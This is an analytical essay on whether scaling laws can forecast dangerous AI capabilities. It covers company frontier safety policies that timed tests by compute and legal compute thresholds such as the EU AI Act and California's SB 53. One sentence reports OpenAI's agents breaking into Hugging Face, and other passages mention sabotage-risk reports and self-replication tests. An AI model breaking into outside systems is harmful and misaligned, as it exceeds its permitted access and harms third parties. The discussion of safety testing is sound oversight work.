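| Training data | Mamba, general text | Mamba, correct answers | Llama, general text | Llama, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.63 | 3.88 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
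| C4 (general web pages) | 3.61 | 4.75 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 3.41 | 4.70 | 3.41 | 4.68 |

The two networks have similar results in every row. But the Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had almost the same loss on general text, even though their losses on the correct answers differed by 0.87. The models trained on The Pile had the lowest loss on general text but did much worse on the correct answers than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. Ranking the models by their loss on general text would have put the best ones at or near the bottom.

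Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the correct answers, not accuracy, so they still leave open the problem that accuracy also depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options. One of their Mamba models never scored above chance on ARC Challenge, even though its loss on the correct answers kept following the curve.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) go further, concluding that loss "fully captures capability" as long as the data stays fixed. They rely mainly on Mayilvahanan's results, but they also trained Transformers with two different layer arrangements and up to 134 million parameters, and measured their accuracy. On several easy tasks, models with the same loss had similar accuracy regardless of arrangement. Du and colleagues had found the same for much larger models that were all trained on the same data.

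Lourie is also lead author on the study that found only 39% of tasks predictable, but the two findings are compatible. Two models with the same loss may have the same abilities even if nobody can tell in advance which abilities a lower loss will bring. In that case, a developer can use loss to choose between two network designs but not to forecast what the chosen model will be able to do, which is what a safety team needs.

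Pretraining loss probably doesn't fully determine benchmark scores, even when the data is fixed. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models with identical pretraining loss differed substantially on later tasks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention another exception, a method that adds layers to a model during training and changes how perplexity translates into accuracy.

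Predicting loss far beyond the fitted data is also hard. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted the same scaling law several times, each time to a different sample of 128 training runs with models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out, mostly because the samples gave very different estimates of the irreducible loss. The researchers also needed to try about 256 combinations of training settings to get an accurate law from such small models. With 16 or fewer, they could not reliably find a scaling law at all.

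### Different companies and different years

Developers often change their training data, since better data is one of the main ways to improve a model. Even a modest change can affect benchmark scores. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same architecture and text sources, varying only the proportions of web pages, code, mathematics and other material. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench.

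A company can account for changes in its training data by training a new series of small models on each new mixture, as Meta did for the compute-to-loss part of its Llama 3 forecast. That costs money, and small models may still score at chance on the benchmark. Outsiders can't do it if a company keeps its data secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Suppose a regulator knows that one company's model has dangerous abilities at a loss of 1.8 nats. Another company's model with the same loss may be weaker or stronger, and even the first company's own model from two years later may have been trained on quite different text.

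Post-training can raise scores at the same pretraining loss, which makes finished models even harder to compare. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that training models on the tasks in a test can make their scores look more predictable, but also mixes the effect of scale with changes in training practice over time. A neat curve through several years of public models may partly reflect developers learning to prepare their models for benchmarks.

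### Better measures than average loss

Average loss counts every token equally, although predicting the next word of a common phrase takes much less skill than predicting the result of a calculation. Ge and colleagues therefore gave each token a weight $w_i$ and replaced the average loss with

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i \ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on token $i$ and $n$ is the number of characters in the text. A small language model with one added layer assigns the weights. An algorithm adjusts that layer until a logistic curve based on the weighted loss matches the known benchmark scores of existing models. The whole procedure used only 550 passages, mostly examples from the benchmarks. In a puzzle about people swapping coloured balls, the method gave high weights to tokens that a model can predict only by reasoning about the swaps.

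They fitted the weights to the smaller models in several public families and tested those weights on larger models from different developers. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, calculated as the square root of their mean squared error.

| Benchmark | Average loss | Loss on correct answers | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15.5 | 18.2 | 3.8 |
| BBH | 24.1 | 28.8 | 4.8 |
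| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 27.3 | 31.4 | 7.9 |
| HellaSwag | 5.6 | 18.2 | 6.7 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 16.3 | 18.9 | 6.1 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | 16.4 | 19.2 | 5.8 |

Weighting made a large difference on every benchmark except HellaSwag, where it did slightly worse than the plain average. The loss on correct answers, which had worked well on Meta's own models, was the worst measure across models from different developers. Ge and colleagues suspect it is too sensitive to differences in training data. Their method needs scores from models that can already do the task to some degree, so it can't supply weights for an ability that no model has.

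Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to forecast benchmark scores instead of using a fixed formula. The network predicts a model's later scores in a training run from its scores so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of text. It learned from 144 public training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run, it predicted the remaining scores with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for logistic curves, even though Hu's team gave the logistic curves the true future loss.

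A version of the network given only past scores achieved about 90% of the improvement, and the token probabilities added the other 10%. Giving the network average loss as well as past scores did not improve on past scores alone. This is evidence against using average loss to predict particular abilities, at least once a developer can measure those abilities directly.

The network also predicted unfamiliar models more accurately. On families outside its training data, including one that was not a pure Transformer, the logistic curves' errors were about four times as large as on familiar models, and the network's errors were much smaller. But Hu and colleagues tested the network only on classification tasks, and it needs a run that is already under way, so a developer could use it to decide whether to stop a run early but not whether to start one.

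Pretraining loss plays no part in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Its authors, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, compared the scores of 77 public models on standard benchmarks and found that three underlying quantities accounted for about 97% of the variation. The largest, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% by itself. The other two mostly reflected reasoning and programming. Writing $S$ for a model's position on these three scales, they assumed

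$$S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f, \qquad \text{error on a harder task} \approx \sigma(\beta \cdot S + \alpha)$$

where $C$ is training compute, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve, and $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ differ between families of models. The constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are the same for every family. On this account, developers differ in how efficiently they turn compute into general abilities, but a given set of general abilities leads to the same performance on harder tasks whoever built the model.

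This lets people forecast a model's abilities without knowing anything about the company's data. Using only weaker models, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how GPT-4 would score on two collections of tasks for *agents*, models that take a series of actions to reach a goal. Programming ability was especially important to the prediction. They could also predict how much stronger models would gain from reasoning step by step. These abilities are closer than quiz-answering to the ones that worry safety researchers. Forecasters still have to wait for the new model's standard benchmark scores, unless they first predict those scores from compute within one model family.

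### What a safety decision would need

An error of a few points matters more when the forecast is close to a limit. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more on a test of hacking, and it forecasts 40% for its next model. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 4 points, about the same as for forecasts from weighted loss on MMLU, the chance of reaching the limit is roughly 0.6%. With a typical error of 16 points, about the same as for forecasts from average loss on MMLU, the chance is roughly 27%. The company could reasonably plan around the first forecast, but the second would hardly help it decide whether to prepare the safeguards.

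Most studies report average errors, but a safety team cares more about the rare case in which a model performs far better than expected. The team needs a reliable range of likely scores, which the Apple team acknowledged it had not provided. Hu's network does give a range, and its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the true scores. That is good calibration, but the highest score it forecasts is one that a model should exceed one time in ten. For a test of serious danger, a company would probably want the score that a model would exceed one time in a hundred or less, and checking such a forecast would require hundreds of comparable cases.

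The forecast would also have to work while models still fail nearly every task, and the Apple team found scores in that range too noisy to fit. It would also have to predict the next large model's scores using much smaller models. An error of 1.5 points over a 6.7-fold increase in compute may grow considerably over a thousandfold increase.

No developer appears to have published a forecast that uses compute to predict pretraining loss, and then loss to predict the score on a dangerous-capability test. Studies that predict scores from loss mostly use exams, reading tests, maths problems and short programs. The nearest attempt is *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), which forecasts scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. The paper compares six methods on 38 existing models. The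 chosen method uses a model's release date, rather than its loss, to predict its Elo rating, which comes from people's judgements of competing models, and then uses the rating to predict the benchmark score.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. They predicted that by the start of 2026 a general-purpose agent whose developers made little effort to improve its performance would solve 54% of the problems, and a state-of-the-art agent would solve 87%. They warned that even this might be too low, because they had not allowed for recent gains from letting models compute for longer before answering. The 33-point gap between the two agents is larger than any error in the table of weighted losses, so a forecast of a dangerous ability would also have to specify how much effort somebody will put into eliciting it.

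## Company policies that tie safety tests to compute

A developer that can't reliably forecast a model's dangerous abilities can still promise to keep testing for them as its models grow. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all made such promises in 2023 and 2024, in documents known as *frontier safety policies*. Their first policies scheduled tests partly by compute, but all three developers have since dropped the compute intervals. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one.

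### Anthropic's fourfold interval

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023. The company based these levels on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A chess program was ASL-1. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was not yet a significant danger. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

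Each level had its own safeguards. Anthropic had to put some in place before it trained a model at that level, mainly security against theft, and others before anyone used the model, such as tests in which outside experts tried to misuse it. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model came close to a level whose safeguards weren't ready. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down access to the model's parameters, and executives would consider deleting them.

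To stop in time, Anthropic had to know when a model was nearing the threshold. It promised to test for the next level's abilities after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, even during a training run, and also every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is roughly the training compute that a developer would have needed to produce an equally good model with the old methods. Next to this definition, Anthropic linked to the 2020 scaling paper and to "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models", which had warned that particular abilities can arrive abruptly.

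Anthropic also wanted a safety buffer, so it aimed to design tests that would give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute away from danger. Suppose the danger starts at an effective compute of $D$, so the tests give a warning from $D/6$. In the worst case, a model is just short of $D/6$ at one test, and the testers find nothing. They test again at four times that compute, or about $2D/3$, and get the warning. Effective compute would still have to grow by a factor of 1.5 for the model to become dangerous, so training can continue while the testers finish their work.

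### Twofold and sixfold intervals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or below with safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if it rated high or below. The company promised to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough.

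OpenAI set no numerical buffer, but it relied more on forecasts than Anthropic did. It would strengthen security if it expected a model to reach a high rating. It also planned research on how dangerous abilities grow with scale. In one example scenario, staff discover a better way of prompting models. New scaling estimates then suggest that a model still in training will reach the critical level for cybersecurity within six months, and OpenAI stops developing it until safeguards are ready.

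In 2024, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* set an aim of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Google DeepMind planned tests that it was confident would give a warning before a model came within a factor of six, or three months of fine-tuning, of one of its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. This left less room for error than Anthropic's scheme, because a model just short of the warning point at one test could be at the critical level by the next, unless Google DeepMind set its tests more cautiously than its rule required.

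To convert these factors into time, suppose that the compute used for the largest models grows 4.5 times a year and that better algorithms are worth another factor of 3. Effective compute then grows 13.5 times a year, and the number of months it takes to grow by a factor $F$ is

$$12 \times \frac{\ln F}{\ln 13.5}.$$

| First policy | Increase in effective compute between tests | Time this takes | Other timing rule | Buffer |
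|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 2 times | 3.2 months | As often as needed | No figure |
| Anthropic | 4 times | 6.4 months | Every 3 months | 6 times |
| Google DeepMind | 6 times | 8.3 months | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 6 times |

At this rate, the factor of 1.5 left over in Anthropic's worst case lasts just under two months. Effective compute grows by a factor of only 1.9 in three months, so Anthropic's calendar rule would usually require a test before its compute rule did. The compute rule mattered most when a company started a training run much larger than its last one, because it then had to test partway through. Anthropic acknowledged that such tests are difficult. A half-trained model has not had all its fine-tuning, and its abilities may not rise steadily with compute during the run.

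### What a buffer assumes

Safety depends on how far a model's abilities are from the dangerous level, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind measured their safety buffers in compute. The scaling laws don't predict how much a given increase in compute will raise those abilities.

An ability can go from absent to usable between two tests. This is a realistic worry because the word-meaning ability appeared between the two largest PaLM models, which differed eightfold in compute. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's schedules would each have required one test between those sizes, and that test might have found partial success or nothing.

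A larger buffer doesn't solve this problem if the early tests have nothing to detect. The buffer works only if some easier ability reliably appears before the dangerous one, and if testers know roughly how much more compute the dangerous one needs. Designing a test to give a warning at one-sixth of the compute needed for the dangerous ability therefore requires a forecast, even though the policy appears to rely only on measurement.

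In October 2024, Anthropic listed several lapses on the page where it logs changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic could not predict the buffer with confidence using its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that "quantitative predictions may become necessary" in future.

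Post-training causes a different problem because it can add abilities without increasing pretraining compute. A company could take a model it had just tested, train it with a better form of reinforcement learning, and make it much better at hacking without coming near a fourfold increase in compute. Anthropic's three-month rule would eventually catch this. Anthropic's definition of ASL-3 also covered abilities that someone could draw out of a model with extra training costing less than 1% of the original run, partly because a thief might do this. But testers can only use techniques they know, and a better one may appear a month after the test.

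### Measuring effective compute

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind published a full procedure for measuring effective compute. Anthropic said it would track how models' capabilities scaled, and gave test loss as an example. Google DeepMind described a metric that uses scaling laws to combine compute, model size, data and algorithmic progress, and linked to the 2017 Baidu study. Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute would mean a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. That fits the 2022 advice to grow model size and data in equal proportion, since the square root of 6 is about 2.4.

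A developer could measure effective compute from loss in four steps.

1. Choose a reference training method and train models with it at several levels of compute.
2. Fit a scaling law, $L = L_\infty + AC^{-\alpha}$, to their losses.
3. Train a new model with better methods and measure its loss $L_{\text{new}}$ on the same text.
4. Solve the formula for the compute at which the reference method would have reached that loss:

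$$C_{\text{eff}} = \left(\frac{A}{L_{\text{new}} - L_\infty}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

If the new model used $10^{25}$ FLOP but matches the loss of a reference model trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$, its better methods had the same effect as tripling the compute. Near Chinchilla's scale, an error of only 0.01 nats in the loss changes the estimated compute by about 30%. The estimate also requires extrapolating the reference curve beyond the models used to fit it, and the curve's floor, $L_\infty$, is uncertain.

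Reinforcement learning causes a deeper problem because pretraining loss doesn't measure improvements from fine-tuning, which Anthropic's definition included. A developer could instead use benchmark scores to estimate how much compute the reference method would have needed to reach the new model's score, but the estimate would depend on the benchmark. Suppose reinforcement learning makes a model as good at programming as a model with ten times the compute, but only as good at biology as one with 1.5 times the compute. Under a fourfold rule, only the programming result would require a new test. An average of the two wouldn't describe the model's progress towards either kind of danger.

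Counting the operations used in reinforcement learning doesn't help much either, because a FLOP used there may not add as much ability as one used in pretraining, or the same kind of ability.

### How the companies dropped the intervals

Anthropic loosened its schedule in October 2024 by extending the calendar rule from three months to six, while keeping the fourfold rule. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did this because the shorter interval had led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. At the growth rate in the example above, the two rules would then have required tests at about the same time. Anthropic also replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's performance, because the science of evaluations was not "mature enough to make confident predictions"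 about the right buffer size.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, which took effect that July, no longer includes a compute interval. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. When it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it analyses that model separately. It also does this within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

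Anthropic also changed its promise to pause. In 2023 it committed to pausing whenever its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. It now argues that the world may end up less safe if one developer stops while less careful ones continue, so it promises to delay mainly in specific situations, such as when it has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards. Even a perfectly timed test is therefore less certain to lead to a pause than it was under the first policy.

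OpenAI removed its twofold rule in 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests every major model it plans to release, and any other new or updated system that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards don't cover. It tests a version during development only if its forecasts and threat analysis suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning could "unlock new capabilities without as much training" as before, which let it release models more often. It gave this as a reason to rely on fast automated tests, but this is also a good reason not to schedule tests by compute.

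The 2025 framework also dropped the low and medium ratings. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that these ratings had been useful for thinking about different models' capabilities, even if they triggered no action. They could also have helped with forecasting, because a record of models moving from low to medium is more useful for predicting capabilities than a series of results that were all below high.

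Google DeepMind replaced its sixfold rule with a promise to test its most powerful models "regularly". Google DeepMind (2025) added that it might test more often, or set its warning points lower, if progress outpaced the existing buffer. A year later, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) tied the full assessment to the first public release of each new frontier model. For later versions of the same model, staff use benchmark scores and facts such as the model's size and origin to check whether a post-training run has materially changed its abilities, then decide whether it needs another full assessment. This addresses the gap in the compute rule, because reinforcement learning can now lead to new tests directly.

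### The pace of progress as a threshold

Anthropic now uses compute in its policy mainly to explain one of its thresholds. Anthropic wants to know when AI has begun to speed up AI research dramatically, because every other danger could then arrive sooner. Under version 3.4, a model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI capabilities as a whole are improving, or are expected to improve, at double the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and double the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automated research must also plausibly be responsible for much of the doubling.

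Anthropic defines "twice as fast" as two years of ordinary progress in one year. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows 9-fold in one year and $9 \times 9 = 81$-fold in two, so "twice as fast" would mean 81-fold growth in one year. With the 13.5-fold annual growth in the earlier example, it would mean about 182-fold growth. Effective compute would then grow fourfold in 3.2 months, half the time it would take at the ordinary rate.

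If a capability index rises by the same number of points each time effective compute doubles, then doubling the pace of progress doubles the slope of the index over time. Anthropic has an index of this kind, the AECI, which is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It used the AECI's slope when it assessed two of its 2026 models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. An advantage of the slope is that it includes gains from reinforcement learning, if they show up in the benchmarks, without anyone having to convert them into FLOP.

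But a change in slope takes time to detect. If a developer releases a model every three months and the pace of progress doubles, the next model will be only three months ahead of the old trend, and it could just be an unusually good model. The developer would need several more models to know that the pace had changed. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar threshold: a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls this a "lagging indicator" and pairs it with a leading one, a superhuman AI research scientist.

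The slope doesn't reveal the cause of a speed-up either. A company might progress faster because it hired more researchers or bought more chips, and outsiders would need internal records to tell why. Anthropic's commitment to outside review covers only some cases. The company must get a review if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version of the risk report leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its governing bodies, asks for one.

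Anthropic has repeatedly revised this threshold, which it wrote "has proven difficult to operationalize." In April 2026 it clarified that the threshold referred to the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it decided that a steady pace would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have slowed without AI tools.

### Whether the tests come in time

*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which announces the policy's third version, describes the policy as a set of "conditional, or if-then, commitments." If a model has a certain ability, the company must have certain safeguards. This approach is attractive because a company that tests properly will find the ability and act on it, even if forecasts of when it would arrive are wrong by years. The first version of the policy required internal forecasts before each training run, but only to inform executives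 and the board.

Critics reply that by the time a test finds a dangerous ability, the dangerous model already exists. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a response to the first version of the framework, Zvi Mowshowitz saw big advantages in learning from each release, but thought the biggest danger was that OpenAI would fail to anticipate a sudden jump in capabilities. Even without a jump, lead time is a problem because safeguards such as stronger security take time to build. OpenAI gave this reason in 2023 for planning to forecast risks.

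OpenAI's handling of biological risk supports the defenders' case. The company noticed its models approaching the high threshold for biology early enough to prepare, and in June 2025 it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model still in development. A critical model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests "over the past few days". On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the critical threshold.

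OpenAI wasn't ready for a model like this. Its 2025 framework required it to halt development of a critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still planning the update eleven days after the announcement, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It allowed Astra work that met its new security rules to continue, but a significant number of other workloads were still paused. It extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools only after the August finding.

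Over the same period, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It did so partly because of Astra and partly because its agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in, so models that OpenAI had not rated critical could already do serious damage. Correctly placing a model below a threshold therefore does not establish that it is safe.

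The record supports the defenders on releases, since OpenAI's tests found Astra's abilities before the public could use the model, and OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards. The critics have the better case on internal development, because OpenAI had a critical model before it had the rules and monitoring for one. A twofold compute rule would have helped only if OpenAI had found a way to count reinforcement learning, the kind of training it paused.

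The if-then approach also depends on tests that give clear results, and the results of Anthropic's tests became less clear as its models improved. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research at the time, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. To avoid relying solely on those judgements, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

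By late September OpenAI wanted an earlier check. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Test results from the model so far can supply part of the safety case, but the rest must cover what the model will be able to do after more training, so a developer would again need a forecast.

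## Compute thresholds in law

Governments were writing compute into law while AI companies were dropping it from their testing schedules. A *compute threshold* is a number of training FLOP above which a developer takes on extra legal duties, such as testing the model, publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents. The American thresholds have mostly been $10^{26}$, and the European Union uses $10^{25}$. None of the laws in the table below bans a model just for exceeding its threshold.

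Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is between the thresholds of $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$. The Nvidia H100, a widely used chip, performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second if it runs at 40% of its top speed for 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, a run of $10^{25}$ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. A run of $10^{26}$ operations costs about $140 million.

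| Law | Compute line (FLOP) | Other condition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biology models | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None, but the developer can contest the result | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | In force since January 2026 |
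| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect January 2027 |

### The American order of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations to keep the federal government informed about the training, who held the model's parameters, how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was $10^{23}$ operations.

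The order also required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of $10^{20}$ operations per second. Running at 40% of that speed, such a cluster would reach $10^{26}$ operations in 29 days, so the government would know which clusters could train a reportable model in about a month.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Earlier that month, Biden's Commerce Department had issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which used a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP to define which models' parameters needed an export licence. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework too.

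### The European presumption

The EU AI Act puts some duties on every developer of a general-purpose model and more on developers of models with "systemic risk". A model falls in the second group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act treats compute as evidence of this, and presumes that a model qualifies if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP on it, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

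The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply, and the developer must evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

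The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It can consider the model's benchmark results, the size of its training data and how many people use it. It can also change the threshold without a new law, as long as neither the Parliament nor the member states' governments object. The Act lists better algorithms as one reason to do so.

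These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to inspect a model, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a developer just for refusing a request for information. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), a 2026 amendment postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI but did not change the August 2026 date for these powers. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice. Official technical standards would give them firmer legal protection, but by October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write standards for general-purpose models.

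### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning one of those with at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and $10 million. Before training started, the developer would have needed a written safety plan, security against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would have banned the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and outside auditors would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

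Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. He objected to its threshold, among other things, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the $10^{26}$ threshold but imposed much lighter duties. Any developer above the threshold must publish basic information about each new model on release, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. From 2027 a state department will recommend updates to the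 definitions every year, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act started closer to SB 1047. The version that passed in June 2025 set thresholds of $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million, and banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the legislature dropped the ban and adopted most of California's approach, including the revenue test. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, SB 315. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

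### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the federal FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Its first version set duties according to the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By early December three bills were competing: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act (compared in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and MONITOR would require the regulator's approval before any release. None of the bills is law.

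The SAFE AI Act comes closest to using compute as a limit. It would let the regulator require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models", which presumably include compute, so the regulator could cap the size of a training run. This would rely on scaling laws much more than any earlier law did, because the regulator would have to know roughly what capabilities the extra compute would produce. Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months.

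### Why legislatures chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the standard argument for these thresholds, which is that a developer knows how much compute a model will take before training it, without running any tests. If the developer plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, it can multiply the two numbers together and then by six to get $4.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

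Compute is expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and most small companies. An inspector could also check the amount of compute a developer reports, because a large training run needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and usually somebody else's data centre. A claim that a model is bad at making weapons is much harder to check.

Finally, models trained with more compute are generally more capable. Here the law relies on scaling laws and on the premises that connect loss to capability and capability to danger. The premise that compute best satisfies is that warning comes early enough.

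How much a legal compute threshold relies on scaling laws depends on what the law uses it for. A rule that a model above $10^{26}$ FLOP is dangerous would need all the premises to hold tightly, and predictions of abilities from loss have been too unreliable for that. Heim and Koessler treat compute as an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. A correlation too weak to forecast a test score can be good enough for this purpose. If a review costs $1 million and would reliably prevent a $1 billion disaster, it is worth reviewing any group of models in which more than one in a thousand would cause such a disaster, even if almost all the reviews find nothing.

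Even if false alarms are acceptable, a compute threshold can still fail by missing dangerous models. If a dangerous model uses too little compute to reach the threshold, nobody is obliged to review it, however good the review process is. The serious objections to compute thresholds are therefore about how models fall below them.

### Ways to stay below the line

The most important is better algorithms. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three every year, the rate used for the company policies. After $t$ years, a model as good as one that originally needed $C_0$ needs only

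$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{3^{\,t}}.$$

If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year, a model that took $10^{26}$ FLOP when Biden signed his executive order would take $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP three years later, which is below even the European threshold of $10^{25}$. Lowering a threshold from $10^{26}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP offsets only about two years of progress at this rate ($\ln 10 / \ln 3 = 2.1$).

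One reply is that the leading companies also have better algorithms and use them in their largest runs, so a new ability should still appear first in a model trained with a lot of compute. People then have a chance to study it and prepare before someone can reproduce it with less compute. This is a fair defence of watching the largest models, but it is less reassuring if the preparation consists of safeguards on the original model, because another developer's model won't have them.

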